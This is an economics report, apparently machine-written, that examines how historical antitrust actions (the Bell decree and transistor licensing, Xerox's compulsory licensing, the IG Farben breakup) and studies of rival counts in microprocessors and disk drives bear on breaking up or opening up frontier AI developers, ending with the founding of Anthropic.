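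Bell's own patenting in telephone technology did not slow down after 1956, which counts against the explanation that the field had fewer new ideas to offer. The total number of patents, a broader measure, did grow somewhat in telecommunications, about half as much as in other fields. Free patents may have helped a little even there, but independent manufacturers did not get real access to Bell's local companies until the 1984 breakup.

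### The transistor licenses

In 1952, four years before the decree, Bell offered other companies the patents on its most important invention, the transistor, for a $25,000 advance against future royalties. Commentators saw this as an attempt to appease the government during the lawsuit, though Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Bell also taught buyers how to make transistors. It published notes and held a nine-day symposium, which more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended.

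Nagler and colleagues find that citations to the transistor patents then rose by about 135 percent relative to similar patents. Companies that had attended a symposium increased their citations about sixfold relative to the comparison level, although companies more interested in the technology were more likely to attend. Companies that had not attended still accounted for two-thirds of the increase, which means many inventors could work from the published material alone.

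The decree later cut the royalty on these patents to zero, but citations did not rise further. Being able to get a license seems to have mattered more than its price. But Bell had already lowered the royalty from 5 to 2 percent in 1953, so the result does not show that a high royalty would have been harmless.

The 135 percent figure rests on 72 patents, and hardly any other invention makes a fair comparison with the transistor, so Nagler and colleagues also compared how often different fields cited the same transistor patents. Citations rose outside telecommunications but barely changed within it. The researchers cannot tell whether licensing produced additional inventions or only made the same ones arrive earlier, but either would mean faster progress.

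### Xerox and the question of who benefits

In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission made Xerox license its copier patents. Xerox had about 95 percent of the American market for plain-paper copiers and had refused to license any competitor. Each company could use three patents free and the rest for at most 1.5 percent of its sales. Unlike Bell, Xerox did not own its customers, and its patents were the main barrier to rivals.

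This time, invention rose in the industry the government had targeted. Mamrak (2023) estimates in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* that other companies filed about 160 more patent applications a year, an increase of 1.4 percent in the relevant technologies. Xerox and its subsidiaries filed 16 to 30 fewer.

Almost all of the gain went to established Japanese companies with experience in copier technology. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) explains that these companies used the patents to make small desktop copiers for customers whom Xerox barely served. Mamrak found no clear gain among American companies. The think tank ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) condemns the order for this reason and notes that Xerox's American market share fell below 14 percent within four years. Mamrak points out that American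 customers still got cheaper and better copiers.

### What an AI developer would have to share

Ordering today's AI laboratories to license their patents would give rivals little. Patents are already public, and a license only removes the threat of a lawsuit. Frontier developers owe their lead mostly to things they have not published, including training methods, data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the experience of their staff. A closer counterpart to the Bell decree would require a developer to release its weights or disclose how it trained them.

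Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it, so a follower could match the leader's current model almost at once. It is less clear how long the benefit would last. Suppose a follower is six months behind and both companies improve at the same speed. If the follower can sell the released model but not build on it, its own research will take six months to reach that level, and by then the leader will be six months ahead again. If it can keep improving the released model, the gap may stay closed. Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so the weights would give researchers a head start.

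An order to disclose methods could help followers for longer than an order to release weights, because they could use the same methods to train later models. The transistor case suggests that written instructions can spread knowledge widely, though direct teaching may spread it further. But a disclosure order would be harder to enforce, because a court can check whether weights work but would struggle to tell whether a developer had left an important detail out of its instructions.

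Either order would help some companies more than others. A startup building a medical or legal product could benefit much as small electronics companies did in the 1950s, because it can find customers without the model developer's permission. A company trying to train the next frontier model would still need large amounts of research compute. Chinese developers, like the Japanese copier makers before them, are experienced and close behind the leader, so a public release of weights could help them at least as much as it helps American startups.

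### Whether the leader would keep investing

The Bell decree is poor evidence on this question. Regulators let Bell earn a set return on its investments, so it had little reason to cut research, and most of the new inventions came from industries where it did not compete. An AI developer, by contrast, would be sharing with direct competitors. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021), in *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?*, found that when patent protection weakened, companies did less research that built on their own inventions, especially smaller companies.

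Xerox's small loss of patents looks more reassuring, but the company took its biggest risk long before the 1975 order. During the 1950s, it spent more than its total earnings developing its first successful office copier. Patent counts after 1975 cannot show whether Xerox would have taken that risk if it had expected to share the results.

The timing of an order would matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model costs $9 billion to develop and brings in an extra $2 billion a month until rivals match it, which would take them six months on their own.

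| When the developer must share | Months ahead | Additional income | After development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | $12 billion | $3 billion gain |
| After 12 months | 6 | $12 billion | $3 billion gain |
| After 3 months | 3 | $6 billion | $3 billion loss |
| Immediately | 0 | None | $9 billion loss |

Sharing after a year would change nothing here, because rivals would already have caught up. Sharing after three months would help them but make the model unprofitable to develop. Each company would then have a reason to wait for another to pay for the next advance, and the best model might improve more slowly even as more developers came close to matching it.

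The example probably exaggerates the danger. Rivals would still need chips to serve the leader's customers, and a developer that stopped improving its models could lose the customers it already had. Royalties could also restore much of the incentive. If rivals together paid the leader more than $1 billion a month from the third month to the sixth, the model would be worth developing again. The Bell decree included a version of this compromise, making old patents free but letting Bell charge for new ones.

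That compromise also gave Bell a reason to delay its patents. Patents issued after the decree could still earn royalties, and from early 1955 Bell's pending patents were issued more slowly than other companies'. Watzinger and colleagues take this as a sign that Bell was delaying them until after the decree. An AI developer that had to share every model it released could similarly hold back its best ones and use them only for its own research. The leader might then keep advancing while its competitors and the public waited longer for better models.

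## The breakup of IG Farben

In 1952, the Allied powers divided the German chemical company IG Farben into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and several smaller firms. The three large successors had their own laboratories and sold many of the same products, so the breakup came much closer than either Bell settlement to turning one company's researchers into direct competitors. It is the nearest historical match to a horizontal breakup of an AI developer, although it took place in a country recovering from a world war.

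### How IG Farben came together

Germany's large chemical companies had belonged to cartels since 1904. Members could leave at any time, so no company would risk giving up its own sales division or brand name. According to Poege's *Competition and Innovation* (2022), the companies merged in 1925 to solve this problem and to raise capital more easily.

IG Farben became the largest chemical company in the world. It held 5.8 percent of all patents by German inventors and 16.5 percent of those in chemistry. By comparison, AT&T held about 2 percent of patents by American inventors. In the late 1920s IG Farben spent 8 to 12 percent of its revenue on research. Three of its scientists won Nobel Prizes.

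IG Farben never brought its research together in one place. It had at least 25 laboratories across Germany, and many of its plants ran their own patent offices. Almost all of the main plants made a broad range of chemicals, so splitting the company by location would create several firms with similar skills.

IG Farben also took part in Nazi crimes. It made synthetic fuel and rubber for the war, used forced labor from concentration camps and built one of its most advanced plants at Auschwitz. One of its subsidiaries supplied Zyklon B, the pesticide that the Nazis used to murder more than a million people.

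### How the Allies divided it

The Allies confiscated IG Farben in 1945, and each occupying power ran the plants in its own zone. About 58 percent of the company's German assets were in the Soviet zone, according to *The Political Process of IG Farben’s Dissolution* (2022). The largest western sites were Ludwigshafen in the French zone, Leverkusen in the British zone and Hoechst in the American zone, which became the centers of BASF, Bayer and Hoechst respectively.

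American officials had wanted much smaller companies. Müller (2022), in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, describes a 1948 plan for about 75 of them. The Allies asked a panel of German businessmen to work out the details, but its chairman, Hermann Bücher, privately wrote that he had taken the job to stop IG Farben from falling apart. The panel argued that only large companies could afford modern research and compete abroad. Managers at several plants disagreed and asked for independence, pointing out that their companies had done well before the merger.

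By 1950 the Western Allies wanted a strong West German chemical industry to help them against the Soviet Union, and they accepted the German panel's plan almost unchanged, according to Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben*. The breakup left three large firms and nine smaller ones, but most of the smaller ones soon became part of the big three, as TU Freiberg's *A fresh start* explains. The case is therefore evidence about creating three large rivals, and it cannot show whether 75 small companies would have kept up the same research.

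Each successor received mainly the patents from its own sites, along with a free license to the others' existing patents. IG Farben's shareholders received shares in every successor, so the new competitors began with the same owners.

### How Poege measured the breakup

The breakup transformed some fields of chemistry and barely affected others. Poege compared the two groups using German patents from 1925 to 1961 in 135 chemical technology classes.

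To measure how much the breakup affected each field, Poege used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. Suppose IG Farben had 30 percent of the patents in a field, and the parts that became its three successors had produced 15, 10 and 5 percentage points of that share. IG Farben adds 30², or 900, to the index as one company and 15² + 10² + 5², or 350, as three, so the breakup lowers the index by 550 points. If a single site had produced all of IG Farben's patents in the field, the breakup would not change the index.

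Poege calculated these figures from patents filed before the war, so that wartime changes could not distort them. The patents named IG Farben's headquarters as the owner, but about 90 percent also listed the inventors and their home addresses. Poege could usually assign each patent to the successor that later owned the research site nearest the inventors' homes. The breakup lowered the index by 1,778 points in synthetic plastics, where IG Farben had 51 percent of patents, and by 146 points in drug development, where it had 15 percent.

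German patents of this period lack citations, so Poege judged their quality by comparing their texts. Poege gave more weight to a patent if it resembled later patents in its field more than earlier ones.

### The rise in patenting

Patenting trends in affected and unaffected fields were similar before the war but diverged after 1952. Poege estimates that in a field where the breakup lowered the index by 200 points, patenting rose 77 percent, or about 36 patents a year, relative to an unaffected field. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 117 percent.

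The table uses Poege's coefficients to compare both postwar periods with the years before the war. The figures are for a field with a 200-point drop, again relative to an unaffected field.

| Patents counted | 1948–1951, compared with prewar | 1952–1961, compared with prewar | Change between the two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −19% | +44% | +77% |
| Applicants unrelated to IG Farben | +2% | +63% | +60% |
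| German inventors | −44% | +17% | +110% |
| Foreign inventors | +46% | +119% | +50% |

The 77 percent figure includes some recovery, because patenting in affected fields was unusually low just before the breakup. The result for companies unrelated to IG Farben is more convincing. Their patenting had no such dip, and it rose by about 60 percent whether measured from the late 1940s or from the years before the war.

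The percentages also depend on how Poege modeled the effect. The formula multiplies patenting by the drop in the index raised to the power of 0.107. This implies a 38 percent increase for a drop of 20 points, which would hardly change competition, and a 126 percent increase for a drop of 2,000. The evidence that patenting rose more in affected fields is much stronger than the estimate for any particular field.

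IG Farben's successors also patented more than a synthetic control that Poege built from German electronics companies, with Siemens and AEG together receiving 65 percent of the weight. These companies had lived through the same war and recovery, but the Allies had not broken them up. Patenting by the two groups moved in parallel until 1952, and then IG Farben's successors pulled ahead. Bell's successors, by contrast, had filed fewer patents than their synthetic control. Poege advises caution about the IG Farben result, since chemistry and electronics could have developed differently for other reasons.

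Some of the first new patents were probably for minor inventions. The number of patents jumped immediately after the breakup, while their average quality fell for a few years and then recovered. The successors no longer had automatic access to one another's new findings, which gave them and their competitors more reason to patent any invention they had. After adjusting for quality, Poege finds a more gradual rise, which is consistent with companies starting new research that took years to produce results.

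### Could the war and recovery explain it?

Bombing, factory removals and the division of Germany could all have affected some fields more than others, but Poege found little sign of this. Inventors came from cities that had lost about a third of their homes, both in the fields more affected by the breakup and in those less affected. In both groups of fields, companies on the Allies' dismantling lists held 8 to 9 percent of the patents by firms other than IG Farben. The share of East German inventors was also similar in the two groups. When Poege adjusted for these factors, separately and together, the estimated increase among companies unrelated to IG Farben stayed between 60 and 73 percent.

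Dismantling is harder to rule out for IG Farben itself, because all of its factories were on the lists. But the western Allies usually removed only some of the equipment, and the successors' sales soon returned to prewar levels.

The return of foreign patenting is a more serious complication. Foreign inventors moved into the affected fields as soon as the patent office reopened in 1948, four years before the breakup. German inventors were then far below their prewar position in those fields, so much of their later gain could be recovery. In 1952–1961 they were only 17 percent above that position, a difference that is not statistically significant. Poege replies that the fields started at different levels after the war and that their trends diverged only after 1952. Poege's reading is supported by a Poisson regression, which estimates that German inventors were about 53 percent above their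 prewar position. However, the four years between the reopening and the breakup are a short period for judging a trend.

The postwar boom might have favored IG Farben's specialties, especially plastics, because the Allies relaxed their last restrictions on much of that industry in 1951. Excluding plastics lowers the estimate for other companies only slightly, to 58 percent. Patenting in unaffected fields also stayed roughly flat during the 1950s, although the whole economy was growing.

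A more demanding check uses only how IG Farben's research in each field was spread among the future successors, not how much the company had invested in the field. Two fields might have been equally important to IG Farben even though it studied one at a single site and the other at three. Patenting rose by about 20 percent for each standard deviation of spread. A boom in the technologies IG Farben favored would not easily produce this pattern, because the spread depended on where the occupation zones happened to divide the company.

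Although the breakup is dated to 1952, the plants had answered to different occupying powers since 1945, so patenting might have begun to rise earlier. But one American observer complained in 1950 that the division was "largely theoretical" and that the plants were working together more closely than before. Poege considers this exaggerated, but continued cooperation would help explain why patenting did not rise sooner.

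### Was this an ordinary antitrust case?

Poege argues that the Allies broke up IG Farben because of its importance to the German war economy, not because they thought its markets lacked competition. This matters because antitrust officials may choose companies whose breakup looks especially promising, and results from those cases would exaggerate what breaking up another company could achieve.

The economist Florian Ederer doubts that the two motives were separate. In *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"* (2021), a response to an earlier draft, he notes that Allied competition policy specifically targeted cartels, often ones led by IG Farben. Other evidence supports his doubt. The American program to break up German monopolies described its work as training in democracy, and Crane, in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, calls the breakup of IG Farben the program's only major success.

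The Allies also dissolved Germany's cartels in 1947, and Poege did not adjust the patent estimates for this. Cartels were common throughout German industry, so their end should have affected the comparison fields too. Poege expects the effect to have been stronger outside IG Farben's fields, since IG Farben already dominated its own without needing a cartel. If ending cartels encouraged invention, the estimated effect of the breakup would be too small, but nobody has measured this.

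Ederer still considers the study very informative and calls the breakup an all-around victory for antitrust policy. But Ederer warns against concluding that competition never reduces innovation, or that breaking up a dominant company always helps. The comparison between fields remains useful even if the Allies had antitrust motives, because their choice of IG Farben does not explain why patenting rose most in the fields where the breakup divided the company's research.

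### Why other companies invented more

The breakup might have helped other chemical companies in two ways. IG Farben had sometimes kept competitors out of its markets, and its successors may have been less able to do so. The successors may also have done more research, and other companies may have learned from it.

Poege mainly credits these spillovers. The evidence comes from 355 companies that had patented regularly before the war. Poege measured how much each company's research overlapped with the fields affected by the breakup, and used old product catalogs to count how many of its products competed with those of IG Farben's successors. Companies with more of either kind of overlap patented more after 1952. When Poege considered both together, research overlap still predicted an increase, though only weakly, while the effect of product overlap was no longer distinguishable from zero.

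Poege also reasons that the end of exclusion should mainly have helped companies that IG Farben had kept out, but companies already competing with it also increased their patenting. In a newer version of *Competition and Innovation*, Poege (2025) adds that the movement of IG Farben's inventors to other employers does not explain the increase.

This is reasonable evidence for spillovers, but exclusion may also explain part of the increase. A company that IG Farben had kept out of chemistry altogether would have had no prewar patents, so it could not be in the sample. The increase among the 355 companies was also smaller than the increase across whole fields, which Poege takes as a hint that newcomers contributed.

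### Did the successors duplicate each other's work?

To look for duplication, Poege used software that converts each patent's text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for patents on similar subjects. Poege then averaged the lists for each company and compared the companies year by year.

BASF, Bayer and Hoechst kept working in the same broad fields after the breakup, but the contents of their patents became less similar. All three worked on plastics and synthetic fibers, for example, but they often took different approaches and ended up with different products. The drop in similarity suggests that the successors were not mostly repeating one another's work. Patents from the industry as a whole also became more varied in the affected fields.

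However, patents cannot reveal all of the waste. An invention must be new to receive a patent, so when two laboratories race to the same discovery, the loser's work may not appear in patent records. Some of the variety may also have come from companies working around their rivals' new patents. And IG Farben's laboratories already overlapped before the breakup, which limited how much new duplication it could create. The patent texts are good evidence that the three successors explored different ideas, but they do not show how much money the companies spent on the same ones.

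### Why an AI developer would be harder to divide

IG Farben's successors inherited working laboratories and factories. Their main sites had belonged to separate companies until 1925, and several of the plants' managers were eager to run them independently again. An AI developer, by contrast, may have one main model, one team that trains it and computing clusters shared by all its researchers. If a court split it in two, each successor would have to rebuild whatever went to the other, and its research could slow down in the meantime. A developer with several independent laboratories would be more like IG Farben.

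Copies of the code and model weights would let each successor continue from what the developer already knew, much as free patent licenses did for IG Farben's successors. But AI developers' secrecy could make it harder for competitors to learn from new discoveries than it was in German chemistry. Chemical companies published their methods when they patented them, so competitors could learn from them even if they could not legally copy them.

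The benefits would also need to arrive much sooner in AI, where the leading models change within months. Poege's estimates average the ten years after the breakup, and the quality-adjusted rise began slowly. The estimates also count inventions across the whole industry, which could increase even while the most advanced laboratory slowed down. They are better evidence that a breakup can help many companies innovate than that it would speed up progress in the best models.

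Common ownership may have weakened competition among IG Farben's successors, since shareholders who owned all three had little to gain from them competing hard. Poege suggests that the breakup might otherwise have had a larger effect. Competition could be weakened in the same way if a court split an AI developer in two and gave its shareholders stock in both successors. People who worry about AI developers racing each other might see that as an advantage.

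The successors still invested after losing the merged company's access to capital. Time's *The Big Mix* later reported that each was paying $30 million a year in interest, with government tax write-offs to help. They could also plan on staying whole, because West Germany had committed to no further breakups. Poege warns in ProMarket, an online publication, that repeated breakups would probably discourage companies from investing in innovation and growth. AI developers depend on investors' confidence, so the expectation of another breakup could do harm even if the first one went well.

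## Microprocessors and disk drives: how the number of rivals affected innovation

Bell, Standard Oil and IG Farben each dominated their industry when governments broke them up. Frontier AI developers already compete with one another, so it matters how innovation changes when an industry goes from two companies to three, or from three to five. There have been too few breakups to learn this from them, but economists have estimated it for computer processors and hard disk drives, two industries that, like AI, had high research costs and fast-improving products.

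Both studies used a structural model. The economist writes down how companies choose prices and research spending and how customers decide what to buy, then adjusts the model until it roughly reproduces the industry's history. Running the model again with a different number of companies gives an estimate of what would have happened, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how companies behave.

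### Intel with and without AMD

Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95 percent of the processors in personal computers between 1993 and 2004. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated how quickly Intel would have improved its chips if AMD had never existed. They measured innovation by speed on benchmark tests rather than by patents. Chip speeds doubled about every seven quarters.

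In the model, each company sets a price and a research budget every three months. Its research either succeeds, which makes its chip 20 percent faster, or fails. The chance of success is ax/(1 + ax), where x is the budget and a measures how efficiently the company turns money into progress. For Intel, a is about 0.001 per million dollars, so spending $1 billion in a quarter gives a 50 percent chance of success, while spending $2 billion gives only 67 percent. Followers can learn from the leader, so a company one step behind gets nearly four times as much from each research dollar as it would at the frontier.

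Processors hardly wear out, and 82 percent of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements, so a monopolist competes with the chips it has already sold. People who own a good chip will not buy another until a much better one comes along. The monopolist can also charge a high price for the upgrade, which makes the research more profitable.

| Companies in the model | Chance that the best chip improves in a quarter | Average price | Total research spending per quarter |
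|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 | $1,672 million |
| Two identical Intels | 50.1% | $147 | $652 million |

Microprocessor innovation would have been 4.2 percent faster without AMD. After ten years, the best chip would have been about 20 percent faster, equal to roughly five months of progress. But prices would have been about 50 percent higher, leaving consumers worse off by $12 billion a year. Intel alone would also have spent twice as much on research as the two companies did together, for only slightly faster progress, because AMD was an efficient innovator and could catch up cheaply as a follower.

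The simulation with two identical Intels is the closest to a horizontal breakup. Innovation is about 20 percent slower than under the monopoly, even though each company has all of the original Intel's research ability. It slows because intense competition halves the price of a chip, and the two companies respond by cutting their combined research spending by more than 60 percent. Splitting the same research budget between two companies would raise the chance of success. By the model's formula, one company spending $1 billion has a 50 percent chance of success, while two companies spending $500 million each have a 33 percent chance individually and a 56 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

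Goettler and Gordon show that other conditions would reverse the result. Two companies innovate more than one if new customers arrive fast enough, because a monopolist can then sell to first-time buyers without persuading existing owners to upgrade. The same is true if customers care a lot about quality and little about price. It also depends on how much followers learn from the leader. If they learn 40 percent as much as the economists estimated, two identical companies innovate 11 percent faster than a monopolist. If they learn nothing, one company eventually falls so far behind that it gives up, and the leader then innovates more slowly.

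AI seems to fit some of these conditions better than processors do. Most customers rent access to a model rather than owning one, and many are new, so a dominant developer would compete less with its own past sales than Intel did. That weakens the main reason the monopolist innovated faster. But knowledge also spreads quickly between AI developers, and in the model strong spillovers favor the monopolist. A less durable product doesn't necessarily favor competition either. When Goettler and Gordon made chips lose their quality faster in the model, innovation fell more with two companies than with one, because customers would pay less for an advantage they could use only briefly.

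The 4.2 percent figure is also fragile. The economists never observed Intel without AMD, so the figure comes from their model, which reproduces average prices and innovation rates fairly well but fails a formal statistical test, as models of this kind often do. An effect that small could easily change sign under different assumptions. The safer conclusion is that AMD had a large effect on prices and a small one on the speed of progress.

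### Why innovation might rise and then fall

Many economists expect competition to increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it, a relationship that looks like an upside-down U on a graph. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found this pattern among British companies, with innovation measured by their American patents. The pattern is also the source of the "sweet spot" that Goldstein and Salib suggest AI may be close to.

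Their explanation starts with an industry of two companies, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in the lead earns $100 million a year and the one behind earns nothing. If competition is weak, two level companies can keep prices high and earn $40 million each. If it is fierce, they earn $10 million each.

Fierce competition gives evenly matched companies a stronger reason to innovate, because pulling ahead now raises a company's profit by $90 million instead of $60 million. But a company that has fallen behind may give up, because catching up is now worth only $10 million a year instead of $40 million.

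Which effect is stronger depends on how often companies are level. When competition is weak, followers catch up quickly and level companies are in no hurry to pull ahead. Most industries are therefore level, and more competition speeds up innovation. Under fierce competition, one company soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so most industries have a clear leader and more competition slows innovation. Aghion and his co-authors also predicted that the gap between leaders and followers would widen as competition increased, and that the curve would be steeper in industries where companies are closely matched. The British data supported both predictions.

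The falling half of the curve depends on an assumption that does not fit AI. In this model a company can never be more than one step ahead, so a leader gains nothing from a further advance and stops innovating. Goettler and Gordon tried a version of their own model in which products were not durable but leaders could keep investing. Followers and companies level with their rivals behaved much as Aghion and his co-authors predicted, but leaders innovated faster as competition grew, so the curve no longer turned down. When products were durable, followers also innovated faster as competition grew.

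Leading AI developers clearly keep investing, so it is less certain that too much competition would slow them. The curve also can't be used to find the ideal number of developers, because "competition" in the theory means how hard two companies compete, which can change without any company entering or leaving the market.

### From a dozen disk-drive makers to three

Disk drives offer better evidence of how the number of companies affects innovation, because that number changed a great deal. The leading disk-drive maker also changed several times in four decades, while Intel led in processors for almost 50 years, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) covers 1996 to 2016, when the number of disk-drive makers worldwide fell from about a dozen to three. Competitors bought most of the companies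 that disappeared. The founder of one drive maker told Igami and Uetake, "Most mergers were to kill competitors, because it's cheaper to buy them."

An earlier version of the study, Igami and Uetake (2016), describes the method in detail. Drives from different makers were nearly interchangeable, so a company with a larger market share probably had lower costs. The economists used market shares to estimate each company's costs, and counted an innovation when those costs fell by a set amount relative to the industry trend. They then measured how often companies chose to innovate, merge or close. If a company rarely innovated when doing so would have raised its profits, they inferred that innovation was expensive.

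A company's estimated chance of innovating rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to three. The replacement effect holds a monopolist back, while two or three companies race to get ahead of each other. Igami had earlier found that the replacement effect explained at least 51 percent of established disk drive companies' delay in adopting new products, relative to newcomers, between 1981 and 1998.

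Beyond three or four companies, the effect of adding a rival depends on how efficient a company is. The most efficient companies continue to innovate more with each added rival, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average companies barely respond, and the weakest often innovate less because they expect to leave the industry anyway. Igami and Uetake call the overall pattern a plateau, and in LSE Business Review they write that it levels off at four or five companies.

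The economists also simulated stricter and looser merger rules. American regulators had generally stopped mergers once three companies remained. Between 1996 and 2011 they blocked none of the high-tech mergers that would have reduced five significant competitors to four, a third of those that would have reduced four to three, and all of those that would have left two or one. The figures below come from slides by Igami and Uetake (2019).

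| Regulators block mergers when this many companies remain | Average number of companies | Total innovations | Average level of the best technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mergers blocked) | 5.80 | 45.45 | 13.62 |
| 3 (actual policy) | 6.24 | 48.79 | 13.73 |
| 6 | 6.46 | 50.48 | 13.75 |

Allowing every merger reduces the number of innovations by about 7 percent, while the strictest merger rule raises it by 3.5 percent. The level of the best technology hardly changes, so most of the additional innovations seem to come from followers catching up, which would bring more companies near the frontier. The differences are small partly because the rules matter only late in the industry's life, when few companies are left.

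The study has a serious gap on the pace of progress. The amount of data that fits on a disk doubled about every year, and the 2016 version assumes this would have happened whatever the number of companies. The model therefore measures how hard companies worked to cut their costs relative to that trend, and its estimates miss any effect of competition on the trend itself. An equivalent AI study would examine which developers keep up while taking the progress of the best models for granted.

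Merger rules can also affect innovation before any merger takes place, because investors may back a new company in the hope that a larger one will buy it. Igami and Uetake include this effect and find that the harm from reduced competition is much greater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 simulation by Hollenbeck with the opposite result, in which mergers attracted enough new companies and investment to make innovation substantially higher in the long run. The two findings are compatible because only one company entered the disk-drive industry during the years Igami and Uetake studied, so there was little entry to encourage. AI startups are still raising money, and a ban on selling to larger developers could discourage some of their investors.

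### What happened after real mergers

In 2011 and 2012, mergers reduced the number of disk-drive makers from five to three. Seagate bought Samsung's drive business, Western Digital bought Hitachi's, and Toshiba received some of Hitachi's production because regulators required Western Digital to give it up. *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) examines what followed, using data on research spending, patents, new models and prices.

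Research spending rose and patenting fell. Seagate and Toshiba introduced more new models than expected, but Western Digital introduced fewer. Bennato and colleagues think the companies filed fewer patents mainly because they no longer duplicated each other's work or needed as many patents for defense. They link the difference between Seagate and Western Digital to regulators' conditions, which kept Western Digital and Hitachi operating separately for years. Seagate could combine its research with Samsung's much sooner, and its research became more productive.

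These results fit Igami and Uetake's prediction that going from five companies to three would do little harm. They are also a warning for anyone planning a breakup, because Western Digital owned two research operations but could not run them as one. Bennato and colleagues point out that they measured new products directly, while Igami and Uetake inferred improvements in manufacturing from market shares.

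Mergers between drug companies look worse for innovation. Bennato and colleagues cite three studies, covering 165, 27 and 65 mergers, that all found a clear drop in innovation on average. But companies may merge because their research is already going badly, and unless a study fully accounts for this, its estimate of the merger's effect will include a decline that would have happened anyway.

Results from other industries are mixed. Some researchers found more research spending or patenting after mergers. In American medical devices and photographic equipment, merged companies produced more patents, but these were less original and less influential. A study of mobile phone operators found that each company invested more in concentrated markets, but total industry investment was no higher. A merged AI laboratory could likewise have a larger research budget than either of its predecessors without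 the industry spending more overall.

### Adding rivals at the AI frontier

Splitting one of the three leading AI developers would leave four, and splitting two would leave five. If AI resembles disk drives, most of the benefit of competition comes before there is a fourth company. The leading models are already nearly equal in quality, and the theory of Aghion and his co-authors predicts that companies try hardest to get ahead of one another when they are nearly level.

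The benefits of adding rivals could level off at a different point in AI. Igami and Uetake's data begin when disk drives were already a mature industry, yet the strongest companies still responded to additional rivals, especially in the early years, when they had more future profit to compete for. AI developers expect their market to grow enormously, so a fourth or fifth leading developer might add more pressure than a fourth or fifth disk-drive maker did, though probably less than the second developer would.

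A successor would also need to be strong enough to respond to that pressure. The weakest disk-drive makers often innovated less when they faced more rivals, and an AI laboratory that had lost half its chips and researchers might be in the same position. Neither structural model includes this loss, because adding a competitor in the model does not take resources from the existing firms.

The two identical Intels innovated more slowly mainly because lower prices made research less profitable. AI developers could keep spending their investors' money for a while even if a breakup started a price war. But if investors concluded that four or five equal competitors could never charge enough to repay them, developers could cut their research budgets well before they ran out of money.

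## The founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI staff

No government has broken up an AI developer. The closest equivalent was a voluntary split at the end of 2020, when several of OpenAI's senior researchers left to found Anthropic, and people who had built GPT-3 together became competitors. OpenAI lost those researchers but kept its models, its computing power and its backing from Microsoft.

### Why the founders left

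OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29, 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They expected their new project to focus less on products and more on research. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, says seven people moved over together. Others soon joined them, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* puts the total at at least eleven.

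The founders wanted to train large models, which they expected to keep improving with scale, and do safety research on those same models. They called this a focused research bet. They had been trying it inside OpenAI but wanted a company that made every decision with it in mind. According to Fortune, they also worried that OpenAI was emphasizing commercial products too much. A press report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* traces the disagreement to the period after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

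Some of the reasons were personal. In a 2026 article carried by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal describe years of disputes among OpenAI's leaders over power, credit and trust. When chief executive Sam Altman asked Dario Amodei to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder.

### Starting without OpenAI's models

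A successor in a court-ordered breakup might inherit models and code, but Anthropic's founders had to build their own. They brought their experience with them, which is hard for an employer to prevent in California because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. The team had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Anthropic (2021) also lists training models from human preferences among the team's earlier research. Much of this work was already public, but few people elsewhere had practical experience of it.

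Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It announced another $580 million on April 29, 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round. The company had about 40 employees by then and planned to spend the money on infrastructure for large experiments.

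Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude that same spring, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company had grown from a handful of people to having a working large language model in little more than a year, and it could not yet have spent most of the money from its second round. Frontier models were much cheaper then, so a laboratory starting from nothing today would find this harder.

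### How long it took to catch up

Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. Anthropic caught up about a year later, in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and reported that the model beat GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks. The company was then a little over three years old.

Anthropic and OpenAI have traded the lead several times since. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the best previous OpenAI model. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Investors had already valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With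 OpenAI* (2026).

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI while using less computing power. By Epoch AI's median estimates, it had about two-thirds as much at the end of 2025. The split therefore added a frontier developer, although this took three years. It is much harder to tell whether the split also made the best models improve faster.

### Arguments about speed

A question on the forum LessWrong, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab…*, gives arguments on both sides. The usual argument that a split speeds up progress is that two groups that once cooperated now compete, which creates race dynamics.

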